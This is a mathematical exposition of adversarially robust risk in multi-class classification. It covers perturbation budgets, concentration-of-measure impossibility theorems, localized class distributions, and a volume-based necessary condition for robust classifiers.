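# Conditions for low adversarially robust risk in multi-class classification

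## Robust risk, perturbation sets and class-conditional distributions

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as a digit to a scanned image or "spam" to an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) credits the term to Szegedy and colleagues, who worked on image recognition, and notes that researchers on spam filtering had encountered the problem much earlier. Many defences followed, and new attacks broke many of them. Theorists then proved results suggesting that every defence must fail, yet people easily recognize slightly altered photographs. Because of this conflict, *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) examines the data rather than the classifier,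 to find what must be true of the classes for a robust classifier to exist, whether or not anyone knows how to train it.

### The problem and the adversary

Let the labels run from 1 to $K$, and let $p$ be a distribution over pairs $(x, y)$ of an input and its label. Let $p_k$ be the probability that the label is $k$, and let the class-conditional distribution $q_k$ be the distribution of the input given that the label is $k$. Two of the $q_k$ may put mass on the same inputs, in which case every classifier sometimes errs, even without an adversary.

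The adversary replaces $x$ with some $x'$ in the input space at distance at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. What a given budget permits depends heavily on the distance:

- The $\ell_2$ distance is ordinary Euclidean length.
- The $\ell_\infty$ distance is the largest change in any one coordinate.
- The $\ell_0$ distance, also known as Hamming distance, is the number of coordinates that differ, by however much.

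In a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels with values between 0 and 1, brightening every pixel by 0.1 is a perturbation of size 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$, 2.8 in $\ell_2$ and 784 in $\ell_0$. Turning one black pixel white is a perturbation of size 1 in all three. Most work uses $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (Pal, Vidal and Sulam, 2024) studies $\ell_0$, where the adversary may change a few pixels completely.

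For a classifier $f$ and a distance $d$, the robust risk is

$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim p}\bigl(\text{some } x' \text{ with } d(x,x')\le\varepsilon \text{ has } f(x')\ne y\bigr).$$

At $\varepsilon=0$ the robust risk equals the ordinary error rate, and it never decreases as the budget $\varepsilon$ grows. It depends only on whether a harmful $x'$ exists, not on whether a real attacker could find it.

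### Risk as mass near the wrong side of a boundary

The decision region $A_k$ of class $k$ is the set of inputs that $f$ labels $k$. For any set $S$, the expansion $S^{+\varepsilon}$ is the set of points within $\varepsilon$ of some point of $S$, and the contraction $S^{-\varepsilon}$ is the set of points of $S$ whose $\varepsilon$-ball lies entirely in $S$. The ball contains only points of the input space, so an image with impossible pixel values does not count as a perturbation.

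A point of class $k$ is safe exactly when every input within $\varepsilon$ of it also gets the label $k$, which is to say when it lies in $A_k^{-\varepsilon}$. The chance that class $k$ contributes an error is therefore the mass of $q_k$ outside that contraction, and averaging over the classes gives

$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\,\bigl(1-q_k(A_k^{-\varepsilon})\bigr).$$

A point lies outside $A_k^{-\varepsilon}$ exactly when some point outside $A_k$ is within $\varepsilon$ of it. The complement of the contraction is therefore the expansion of the complement of $A_k$, so class $k$'s term equals the mass that $q_k$ places in or within $\varepsilon$ of the other classes' regions. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, write the two-class risk in this second form.

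In Euclidean space, the formula also implies that safe points of different classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart for any classifier $f$, which is why this distance appears so often in the subject. If a safe point of class 1 and a safe point of class 2 were within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, their midpoint would be within $\varepsilon$ of both, so $f$ would have to label it both 1 and 2.

Some rules for these operations are useful in proofs. The contraction of an intersection is the intersection of the contractions, and the expansion of a union is the union of the expansions. By the triangle inequality, expanding a set twice by $\varepsilon$ gives a set contained in its single expansion by $2\varepsilon$. Expanding a set and then contracting it gives a set that contains the original and is sometimes larger. For example, on the line with $\varepsilon=1$, the points 0 and 1 expand to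 the interval from −1 to 2, which contracts to the interval from 0 to 1.

Pydi and Jog show that expanding a measurable set by closed balls can produce a set that is not measurable in the usual (Borel) sense, so its probability is undefined. They solve this by using a larger family of measurable sets. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) point out in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* that the problem disappears with open balls. It never arises for finite datasets.

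To illustrate the formula in one dimension, suppose the two classes are equally likely, with class 1 uniform on $[0,1]$ and class 2 uniform on $[2,4]$. The classifier predicts class 1 below 1.5 and class 2 at or above it, so it makes no errors on unperturbed inputs. The contraction of its class 1 region is the set of points below $1.5-\varepsilon$, and the contraction of its class 2 region is the set of points at or above $1.5+\varepsilon$.

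| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Class 1 mass outside its contraction | Class 2 mass outside its contraction | $R(f,\varepsilon)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |

The gap between the classes is 1, so 0.5 is the largest perturbation size that keeps the robust risk at zero. Above 0.5, the error on class 1 grows twice as fast as the error on class 2, because class 1 has twice the probability density near the threshold.

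### Three meanings of "adversarial example"

Robust risk counts an attack as successful when the classifier's answer differs from the original label. Other authors count differently. Suppose that every input has a true label $c(x)$ and that the adversary moves $x$ to $x'$. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare $f(x')$ with:

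- Prediction change: the attack succeeds if $f(x')\ne f(x)$, even if $f$ was wrong to begin with.
- Error region: it succeeds if $f(x')\ne c(x')$, so that $f$ is mistaken about the new input.
- Corrupted instance: it succeeds if $f(x')\ne c(x)$. This is the definition behind $R(f,\varepsilon)$.

Gourdeau and colleagues call the error-region version "exact in the ball" and the corrupted-instance version "constant in the ball".

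All three definitions agree if $f$ classifies the original inputs correctly and the true label never changes within the budget. Both assumptions nearly hold for photographs and small budgets, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues treat the definitions as almost equivalent in practice.

These risks can also differ greatly. Diochnos and colleagues study conjunctions, rules that answer 1 only if every bit on a list equals 1. Suppose the inputs are uniformly random bit strings, the true label is 1 only when the first two bits are 1, the classifier wrongly requires the first twenty to be 1, and the adversary can flip up to three bits. The adversary can change a prediction from 0 to 1 only if at most three of the first twenty bits are 0, so the prediction-change risk is about 0.13%. Three flips are always enough to reach the error region, by setting the first two bits to 1 and making sure that at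 least one of the other eighteen is 0, so the error-region risk is 100%. Measured against the original label, the risk is about 25%, nearly all of it from the quarter of inputs whose true label is 1.

Diochnos and colleagues and Gourdeau and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because, under the original-label definition, even the true labelling can have positive robust risk. Gourdeau and colleagues give the example of parity, where the label records whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so the true labelling has robust risk 1 when the adversary can flip a single bit.

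That objection is fair if the aim is to learn a target function faithfully, but it has less force when the question is whether a robust classifier exists. Under the error-region definition, the true labelling has an empty error region, so the least possible risk is zero for every distribution of inputs and there is nothing left to characterize. (Learning that labelling from examples is still hard, and Gourdeau and colleagues study that problem.) The original-label definition also doesn't require perturbed inputs to have a true label, and it still makes sense when classes overlap and no function $c$ exists. It is also more common; the thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the exact-in-the-ball notion as much less studied.

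*Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), for instance, still treats prediction change as a separate quantity. If an attack succeeds against the original label, either $f$ already misclassified $x$ or the perturbation changed a correct prediction. Robust risk is therefore at most the ordinary error rate plus the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the prediction.

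### Hard classifiers, randomized classifiers and the least robust risk

So far $f$ has been a hard classifier, with one label per input. A randomized (or soft) classifier gives each input a probability for every label, $f(x)=(f_1(x),\dots,f_K(x))$, and then picks a label at random with those probabilities. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) treats hard classifiers as the special case in which all the probability falls on one label. The adversary knows the probabilities but has to choose $x'$ before the random draw, so against a point of class $k$ he looks for the place where $f_k$ is lowest:

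$$R(f,\varepsilon)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\int\ \sup_{d(x,x')\le\varepsilon}\bigl(1-f_k(x')\bigr)\,dq_k(x).$$

The least robust risk $R^*$ is the infimum of the robust risk over all randomized classifiers, for a fixed budget and distribution. García Trillos and colleagues prove that some classifier attains it in Euclidean space and some other spaces. No trained network can have a robust risk below $R^*$, because the infimum is taken over a class that includes every function a network can represent.

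At budget 1, the robust risk of the threshold classifier above is well above this lower bound. Moving its threshold from 1.5 to 2 lowers the robust risk from 0.375 to 0.25, because the adversary can then cause errors only on the half of class 2's mass that lies between 2 and 3. No classifier does better. For every $s$ between 0 and 1, the adversary can move both the class 1 point $s$ and the class 2 point $2+s$ to $1+s$. The probabilities that a classifier assigns to the two labels there add up to at most 1, so the error probabilities of the two points add up to at least 1. The risk is lowest when all of that error falls on class 2, whose weighted density is 1/4, compared with 1/2 for class 1. Over an interval of length 1, this gives a robust risk of at least 1/4, so $R^*=0.25$.

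A hard classifier attained the minimum here. Without an adversary, some hard classifier is always optimal, for any number of classes. With an adversary, this is still true for two classes, by a result that *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) cites, but it can fail with three. *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives a three-point example in which the lowest robust risk with equal class shares is 1/2, while every hard classifier has a robust risk of at least 2/3.

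### Localization and concentration of measure

Localization and concentration of measure both affect whether $R^*$ is low. A distribution $q$ is localized if nearly all its mass lies in a set of very small volume. The 2024 definition by Pal and colleagues requires a set $S$ with $q(S)\ge 1-\delta$ and volume at most $Ce^{-\lambda}$, where a larger $\lambda$ means stronger localization. (They write $\varepsilon$ for $\lambda$, though it is not a perturbation budget.) Their 2023 paper called such distributions "concentrated", but they changed the word to avoid confusion with concentration of measure.

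Concentration of measure is a statement about distances. Its usual gauge is the concentration function

$$\alpha(t)=\sup\{\,1-q(S^{+t}) : q(S)\ge 1/2\,\},$$

the most mass that can lie farther than $t$ from a set holding at least half of it. If $\alpha$ falls quickly, almost every point is near every such set. This is the fact behind the theorems that rule out robust classifiers for widely spread classes.

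Pal and colleagues separate the two ideas with the uniform distribution on the cube $[0,a]^n$, for $a$ between 0 and 1. A part of this cube that holds a fraction $1-\delta$ of the mass has volume $(1-\delta)a^n$, which gives

$$\lambda=n\log\frac1a+\log\frac1{1-\delta}.$$

The distribution becomes more localized as $a$ shrinks and, for fixed $a<1$, as the dimension $n$ grows. Even with $a=0.9$, the whole distribution occupies only about $10^{-36}$ of the unit cube's volume when $n=784$.

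Its concentration in Hamming distance does not depend on $a$ at all. Dividing every coordinate by $a$ turns $[0,a]^n$ into the unit cube without changing which coordinates of two points differ, so the concentration function is the same for every $a$. Pal and colleagues bound it by $2\exp(-t^2/n)$. With 10,000 coordinates and $t=300$ the bound is about 0.00025: from all but that fraction of points, changing 3% of the coordinates is enough to enter any given set that holds half the mass. (Euclidean distances do shrink along with the cube, so there the concentration function changes with $a$.)

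A distribution can therefore have both properties, and localization alone does not guarantee low robust risk. All $K$ classes could be concentrated on the same small set, where no classifier could tell them apart. The sufficient condition, strong localization, therefore also requires distance between the classes.

### The question

A classifier that always predicts the largest class has robust risk $1-\max_k p_k$ at every budget, so $R^*$ is never higher than this. If 95% of the pictures show dogs and 5% show cats, always answering "dog" has a robust risk of only 5%, but it never identifies a cat. With $K$ equally common classes the upper bound is $1-1/K$, and a low $R^*$ means one far below it. Pydi and Jog observe that with two classes, zero risk requires supports at least $2\varepsilon$ apart. Conversely, if every two of $K$ supports are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, their $\varepsilon$-expansions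 are disjoint, and a classifier that answers $k$ on the $k$-th expansion has zero robust risk. Checking the distance between each pair of supports is therefore enough to establish zero robust risk for any number of classes.

Real classes may be closer than that in places, leaving a small amount of probability mass in conflict. For which class-conditional distributions is $R^*$ still low, and does the answer change when $K > 2$?

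## Why widely spread classes cannot be classified robustly

In high dimensions, most of a region's volume can lie close to its surface. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has 99.96% of its volume within 0.01 of the surface. If a class is spread evenly over such a region, almost all of its points are close to inputs with another label. Isoperimetric inequalities extend this observation to regions of any shape by giving the minimum amount that a set of a given volume grows when it expands.

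### The argument

We scale the input space to have volume 1. Let $\alpha$ be the concentration function of the uniform distribution on this space, and let $U_k$ be the maximum density of class $k$. Suppose the region $A_k$ that the classifier assigns to class $k$ fills at most half of the space.

1. The complement of $A_k$ fills at least half of the space.
2. By the definition of $\alpha$, expanding that complement by $\varepsilon$ leaves out a volume of at most $\alpha(\varepsilon)$.
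3. The part left out is the contraction $A_k^{-\varepsilon}$, which contains the safe points of class $k$.
4. The mass of a set is at most its volume times the greatest density, so $q_k(A_k^{-\varepsilon})\le U_k\,\alpha(\varepsilon)$.

Therefore, at least a fraction $1-U_k\alpha(\varepsilon)$ of class $k$ is either already misclassified or can be moved so that it is. The argument does not depend on how the classifier was trained.

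At most one of the $K$ regions can fill more than half of the space, so at most one class escapes the argument. If $U$ is the largest of the $U_k$, every hard classifier has

$$R(f,\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \bigl(1-\max_k p_k\bigr)\bigl(1-U\alpha(\varepsilon)\bigr).$$

When $U\alpha(\varepsilon)$ is small, no hard classifier does much better than always predicting the largest class.

### The sphere and the cube

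Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, applied this argument to two input spaces. The first is the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions with geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path along the surface. Among sets that cover at least half of the sphere, a half sphere grows least when expanded. If $V_k$ is the greatest density of class $k$ relative to the uniform density, the fraction of the class that an adversary can defeat is at least

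$$1-V_k\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

For $V_k=1$, $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 98.7%. It also holds for the Euclidean and $\ell_\infty$ distances, because these never exceed the geodesic distance between two points of the sphere.

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 lie in the cube $[0,1]^n$ instead. No single shape grows least there, so the proof starts from Gaussian vectors, for which the slowest-growing sets are half-spaces. Let $\Phi$ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Applying $\Phi$ to every coordinate of a standard Gaussian vector gives a uniformly random point of the cube. The slope of $\Phi$ is never more than $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so this map shrinks all distances by a factor of at least $\sqrt{2\pi}$. A set of volume $v$ in the cube therefore expands to a volume of at least

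$$\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(v)+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\bigr).$$

Setting $v=1/2$ and using a standard bound on the normal tail gives the theorem: with probability at least

$$1-U_k\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

a point of class $k$ is misclassified or has an adversarial example within Euclidean distance $\varepsilon$. (The published theorem has $2\pi$ in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues point out that the proof gives $\pi$.)

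For a class spread uniformly over the whole cube, $U_k=1$, and the lower bound for a budget of 1 is $1-0.0432/6.283$, or about 99.3%. Two classes that each fill one half of the cube uniformly have $U_k=2$. They do not overlap, so a classifier that gives each class its own half makes no errors on unperturbed inputs, but an adversary with budget 1 defeats it on at least 98.6% of the data. This budget is small compared with the distance between two random points of a 784-dimensional cube, which is about 11.4, and the cube's diagonal, which is 28.

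The bound is nearly exact for small budgets. For example, suppose a classifier predicts class 1 when the first pixel is below 0.5. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, its safe points for class 1 are those whose first pixel is below 0.4. These points fill 0.4 of the cube in any dimension, and the upper bound from the expansion formula is 0.401. The same classifier shows why the cube theorem is weak for $\ell_\infty$, where budgets are usually well below 1. Expanding the other half of the cube by 0.1 in $\ell_\infty$ also adds only 0.1 to its volume, however large $n$ is.

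Shafahi and colleagues prove a separate lower bound, $1-2U_k\exp(-\varepsilon^2/n)$, on the fraction of a class that an adversary can cause to be misclassified by changing at most $\varepsilon$ of the $n$ pixels. With 784 pixels and $U_k=1$, changing at most 65 pixels is enough for at least 99.1% of the class.

An adversary can move points out of a smaller region more easily. In a problem with 1,000 classes, at least one region fills no more than a thousandth of the cube. If a class is uniform on a region of volume 1/1000, then $U_k=1000$, but the expansion formula with $v=0.999$ shows that a budget of 0.5 is enough to cause misclassification on 99.3% of the class.

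Randomizing the predictions doesn't help much. For a volume $v$ slightly below $1/K$, choose $m_k$ so that $f_k\le m_k$ on a volume of at least $v$ and $f_k<m_k$ on a volume of at most $v$. The $K$ sets where $f_k<m_k$ are too small to cover the cube, so at some input every $f_k$ is at least $m_k$, and the $m_k$ therefore add up to at most 1. The set where $f_k\le m_k$ has volume at least $v$, so for a large enough budget its expansion covers almost the whole cube, and the adversary can reduce the chance of a correct answer to $m_k$ for almost all of class $k$. Letting $v$ tend to $1/K$ gives

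$$R^*\ \ge\ 1-\max_k p_k-U\Bigl(1-\Phi\bigl(\Phi^{-1}(1/K)+\sqrt{2\pi}\,\varepsilon\bigr)\Bigr).$$

If ten equally common classes each fill a tenth of the cube uniformly, then $U=10$. At $\varepsilon=1.5$, every classifier has a robust risk of at least 0.83, compared with 0.9 for always giving the same label.

### Related theorems with other assumptions

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies two classes spread uniformly over concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3. It concludes that if a classifier gets some fraction of the inner sphere wrong, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(a)/\sqrt n$, where $a$ is the accuracy and $n$ is the dimension. In 500 dimensions, with an error rate of 1%, this average distance is at most about 0.10. One network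 trained for the paper made no errors on 20 million random test points, but an adversarial attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18.

This theorem doesn't bound $R^*$. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so a classifier that compares the input's length with 1.15 has zero robust risk for every budget below 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network with quadratic units that separated the spheres perfectly given enough data.

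Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*) assume that a smooth generator $g$ produces each image from a standard Gaussian vector $z$ in $d$ dimensions. Smoothness means that moving $z$ by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $\omega(t)$, for some increasing function $\omega$. They give a lower bound on how often a prediction can change within the perturbation budget. Each such case is also an error in robust risk, because at least one of the two labels is wrong, so the same lower bound applies to robust risk. The bound holds even when the images lie on a thin surface, where their density in image space is infinite.

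If the classifier gives each of the $K$ labels to an equal share of the images, the fraction whose prediction can change within budget $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$K\bigl[\Phi(a+t)-\Phi(a)\bigr],\qquad \Phi(a)=1-\tfrac1K,\quad t=\omega^{-1}(\varepsilon).$$

For $t=1$ this is 68% with two classes, 89% with ten and 96% with a hundred. A typical $z$ has length about $\sqrt d$, so $t=1$ is a small step when $d$ is large. For $K\ge5$, Fawzi and colleagues also give a simpler bound on the remaining fraction,

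$$\sqrt{\pi/2}\;e^{-t^2/2}\,e^{-t\sqrt{\log(K^2/(4\pi\log K))}},$$

which decreases as $K$ grows. (Their last factor has $\varepsilon$ where this formula has $t$; the two agree when $\omega(t)=t$.) The conclusion depends on one smooth, high-dimensional generator for all the classes. Fawzi and colleagues reason in the other direction as well: if human vision really is robust to small perturbations, no such generator can describe natural images.

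Mahloujifar and colleagues use the error-region definition. Their result, as summarized by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, is that adversarial examples are inevitable if the classifier is imperfect and the distribution has strong concentration of measure, as the uniform distribution on the cube does. Like the theorem about concentric spheres, this result does not apply to a perfect classifier. Pal and colleagues report that Dohmatob (2019) extended the impossibility results to distributions on more general manifolds, and note that his guarantees also need a sufficiently flat distribution.

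### When the adversary chooses the wrong label

In a targeted attack, the adversary picks a label $j$ in advance and must move the input into $A_j$. With many classes, $A_j$ may fill far less than half of the cube, so the basic argument doesn't apply directly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026) solve this by expanding the target region twice.

If $A_j$ has volume greater than $\alpha(\varepsilon_0)$, then its expansion by $\varepsilon_0$ fills more than half of the cube. Otherwise, the set $B$ of points farther than $\varepsilon_0$ from $A_j$ would fill at least half, and expanding $B$ by $\varepsilon_0$ would leave out a volume of at most $\alpha(\varepsilon_0)$. But that expansion leaves out all of $A_j$, whose volume is greater than $\alpha(\varepsilon_0)$, which is a contradiction. Expanding $A_j$ by a further $\varepsilon$ therefore leaves out a volume of at most $\alpha(\varepsilon)\le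 e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$.

If every region has volume at least $V_0$, we can take $\varepsilon_0$ just above $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$. Then, for every pair of labels $i\ne j$, at least a fraction $1-U_ie^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}$ of class $i$ is within distance $\varepsilon+\varepsilon_0$ of a point labelled $j$. For regions of equal volume, $\varepsilon_0$ is about 0.86 with ten regions and 1.48 with a thousand. With ten such regions, $U_i=1$ and $\varepsilon=1$, an adversary who can move points a distance of 1.86 can send at least 95.7% of a class to any other label.

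The theorem requires $V_0$ to stay fixed as the dimension grows. Since the volumes of the regions add up to 1, $V_0$ is at most $1/K$, so the number of classes must not grow with the dimension either. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that the extra perturbation needed to choose the label becomes negligible in high dimensions. They hold the mean squared change per pixel, $\varepsilon^2/n$, fixed, so $\varepsilon$ grows like $\sqrt n$ while $\varepsilon_0$ stays the same. If the Euclidean size $\varepsilon$ is fixed instead, the extra perturbation doesn't shrink relative to it.

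They defend the condition on volumes by arguing that an accurate classifier must give every class a considerable part of the cube. This is doubtful for localized classes, which they also report finding in image data. A classifier can be accurate on a class that occupies a tiny volume while giving it only a tiny region. If that volume is $e^{-cn}$ for some constant $c$, then $\varepsilon_0$ is about $\sqrt{cn/\pi}$ and grows as fast as $\varepsilon$, so the theorem no longer implies that the extra perturbation for targeted attacks is negligible. The experiments separately support the claim. On three image datasets, targeted attacks needed only slightly larger perturbations than untargeted ones, and the gap narrowed as resolution increased.

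### When the greatest density is exponentially large

Every bound that contains $U$ becomes useless when $U$ is large enough. A localized class, with mass at least $1-\delta$ in a set of volume $Ce^{-\lambda}$, must have a density of at least $(1-\delta)e^{\lambda}/C$ somewhere. The lower bound for the cube therefore falls below zero once $\lambda$ is larger than about $\pi\varepsilon^2$. For example, a class uniform on $[0,0.9]^{784}$ has a density of $0.9^{-784}$, or about $e^{82.6}$, so the theorem gives no information about it for budgets up to about 5.

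A robust classifier may not exist even when the bound is useless. For example, if two classes each fill half of $[0,0.9]^{784}$ uniformly, dividing all coordinates by 0.9 turns this into the earlier problem with two halves of the unit cube. Any classifier that splits the smaller cube evenly between the two labels therefore has a robust risk of at least 98.6% at a budget of 0.9.

Shafahi and colleagues use a similar scaling argument to show that dimension alone doesn't determine the limit on robustness. They take the 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits in MNIST and replace each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. This multiplies the number of dimensions by $b^2$ and Euclidean distances between images by $b$. A classifier for either size can handle the other by first enlarging the images or averaging each block, so the large images have the same limit at budget $b\varepsilon$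 as the originals have at $\varepsilon$. The increase in $U$ exactly cancels the effect of the extra dimensions.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which has 3,136 dimensions, with the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, which have 3,072. Classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to attack, even after training on adversarial examples. They attribute this partly to a smaller $U$, since neighbouring pixels in CIFAR-10 are less strongly correlated, but they did not measure $U$, and they tested particular classifiers rather than the best possible ones.

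If a class lies on a surface of zero volume, $U$ is infinite. Shafahi and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to every pixel, which gives the class positive volume, and then attacking the noisy images. This makes $U$ finite, but if the noise is weak and the surface has far fewer dimensions than the cube, $U$ is still exponentially large. They also consider letting the classifier answer "don't know" over most of the cube. That answer counts as an error in robust risk, so the adversary would only have to push inputs into the "don't know" region.

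### A class on a spherical cap

Pal and colleagues give an example in which the density is unbounded and a robust classifier exists. The inputs lie on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, with geodesic distance. Let $\theta$ be the distance of an input from a fixed point $P$. Class 1 occupies the cap $\theta\le0.1$, with density proportional to $1/\sin^{n-2}\theta$. Class 2 is uniform on the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally likely.

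The points at distance $\theta$ from $P$ form a smaller sphere whose area is proportional to $\sin^{n-2}\theta$. This factor cancels the one in the density, so under class 1 the distance $\theta$ is uniform between 0 and 0.1. The density is infinite at $P$, so the sphere theorem is useless for class 1.

Consider the classifier that predicts class 1 when $\theta\le t$, which is the same as cutting the sphere with a half-space. Let $\sigma(\theta)$ be the share of the sphere's area within distance $\theta$ of $P$. For $t$ between 0.1 and $0.1+\varepsilon$, an adversary can move a class 1 point out of the cap $\theta\le t$ if its $\theta$ is above $t-\varepsilon$, and can move a class 2 point into that cap if its $\theta$ is at most $t+\varepsilon$. The robust risk is therefore

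$$R=\frac12\min\Bigl(1,\frac{0.1+\varepsilon-t}{0.1}\Bigr)+\frac12\cdot\frac{\sigma(t+\varepsilon)-\sigma(0.1)}{1-\sigma(0.1)}.$$

Pal and colleagues put the boundary at the edge of the class, $t=0.1$. The first term is then $5\varepsilon$ for $\varepsilon$ up to 0.1. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the adversary can defeat the classifier on every point of class 1, and the robust risk has reached 0.5, the same as for a classifier that always answers "class 2".

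Moving the boundary outward to $t=0.1+\varepsilon$ makes the first term zero. The second term becomes approximately $\sigma(0.1+2\varepsilon)/2$, which is tiny in high dimensions because almost all of the sphere's area lies near the equator, at a distance of about 1.57 from $P$. For $n=100$ the robust risks are:

| Budget $\varepsilon$ | Boundary at 0.1 | Boundary at $0.1+\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
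| 0.05 | 0.25 | below $10^{-70}$ |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | below $10^{-53}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | about $5\times10^{-7}$ |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.0017 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

No other choice of $t$ gives a lower risk at these budgets. Moving the boundary back towards $P$ exposes class 1 mass at a rate of 10 per unit of distance, while class 2 has at most about 4 per unit. Moving it farther out only exposes more of class 2.

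The example is consistent with the sphere theorem because each class fails a different condition of the theorem. Class 1 has a small region but an unbounded density. Class 2 has an almost uniform density, but its region covers more than half of the sphere. The robust risk rises sharply as $0.1+2\varepsilon$ approaches 1.57, since the adversary can then move much of class 2 across the boundary.

Pal and colleagues also describe a version in which class 2 is localized around the opposite point, $-P$, at distances uniformly distributed between 0 and $\pi/2$. The two supports are 1.47 apart, so the boundary at $0.1+\varepsilon$ gives zero robust risk for budgets below 0.73. At $\varepsilon=0.8$, the robust risk is 0.04, compared with 0.45 with the original class 2.

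The same problem arises without the infinite density at $P$. Suppose class 1 is instead uniform on its cap, with $n=100$. Its density is finite, though about $10^{100}$ times the uniform density on the sphere, and almost all of its mass lies near the cap's edge. With the boundary at 0.1, an adversary with a budget of only 0.005 can cause the classifier to misclassify 99.4% of class 1. With the boundary at $0.1+\varepsilon$, the robust risk is the same as in the last column of the table, because the adversary cannot move any point of class 1 across the boundary and class 2 is unchanged.

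## What a robust classifier implies about volume

The impossibility theorems bound the volume of a class's safe region and then multiply that bound by the class's greatest density. The volume bound doesn't depend on the density, so it also restricts classes with unbounded density. If a classifier has low robust risk, at least one class must have most of its mass in its safe region, which is small. In 2023, Pal and colleagues formalized this as a necessary condition for robust classification.

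### The theorem for Euclidean perturbations

Let the input space be the unit ball $B$ in $n$ dimensions, with volume $v_n$ and Euclidean distance. Assume every class lies at least $\varepsilon$ from the boundary of $B$, so all the data lie within distance $1-\varepsilon$ of the centre.

Theorem: if a hard classifier $f$ has $R(f,\varepsilon)\le\delta$, then some class $k$ has a set $S$ with

$$q_k(S)\ge1-\delta,\qquad \mathrm{Vol}(S)\le \mathrm{Vol}(A_k)(1-\varepsilon)^n\le \mathrm{Vol}(A_k)\,e^{-n\varepsilon}.$$

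If the $K$ classes are equally common, every class has such a set with $1-K\delta$ in place of $1-\delta$. In the terms introduced earlier, the class is localized with $C=\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)$ and $\lambda=n\varepsilon$.

The proof has five steps.

1. The robust risk is the average of the class errors $1-q_k(A_k^{-\varepsilon})$, with weights $p_k$. Since the average is at most $\delta$, at least one class has an error of at most $\delta$. Let $k$ be that class.
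2. Let $S$ be the part of $A_k^{-\varepsilon}$ within radius $1-\varepsilon$. Class $k$ has no mass outside that radius, so $q_k(S)=q_k(A_k^{-\varepsilon})\ge1-\delta$.
3. Around each point of $S$, the full Euclidean ball of radius $\varepsilon$ lies inside the input space and has label $k$ throughout. The set $S+\varepsilon B$, which contains every sum of a point of $S$ and a vector of length at most $\varepsilon$, therefore lies inside $A_k$.
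4. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality states that $\mathrm{Vol}(E+F)^{1/n}\ge\mathrm{Vol}(E)^{1/n}+\mathrm{Vol}(F)^{1/n}$ for nonempty compact sets $E$ and $F$. For two balls it is an equality, because their radii add. Taking $E=S$ and $F=\varepsilon B$ gives $\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)^{1/n}\ge\mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n}+\varepsilon v_n^{1/n}$. (If $S$ is not compact, the same argument works for compact subsets whose volumes approach that of $S$.)
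5. Since $A_k$ lies inside $B$, $v_n$ is at least $\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)$. Therefore $\mathrm{Vol}(S)^{1/n}\le(1-\varepsilon)\mathrm{Vol}(A_k)^{1/n}$, and raising both sides to the power $n$ gives the theorem.

For $n=784$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the factor $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ is about $e^{-83}$, or $1.3\times10^{-36}$. This is best read as a fraction of the ball's volume, because the unit ball in 784 dimensions has a volume of only about $10^{-653}$.

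The argument works for any norm if the input space is the unit ball of that norm, since the set of allowed perturbations is then a scaled copy of the input space. It also covers randomized classifiers, with $2\delta$ in place of $\delta$. If a randomized classifier has robust risk $\delta$, the adversary can reduce the probability of a correct answer to 1/2 or less on at most $2\delta$ of the data. On the rest, the true label has probability above 1/2 throughout the perturbation ball, so a hard classifier that outputs the most probable label is correct there.

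### The clause about many classes

The robust risk is at most $\delta$ and is a sum of nonnegative terms $p_k(1-q_k(A_k^{-\varepsilon}))$, so each term is at most $\delta$. The error on class $k$ is therefore at most $\delta/p_k$, which equals $K\delta$ when the classes are balanced.

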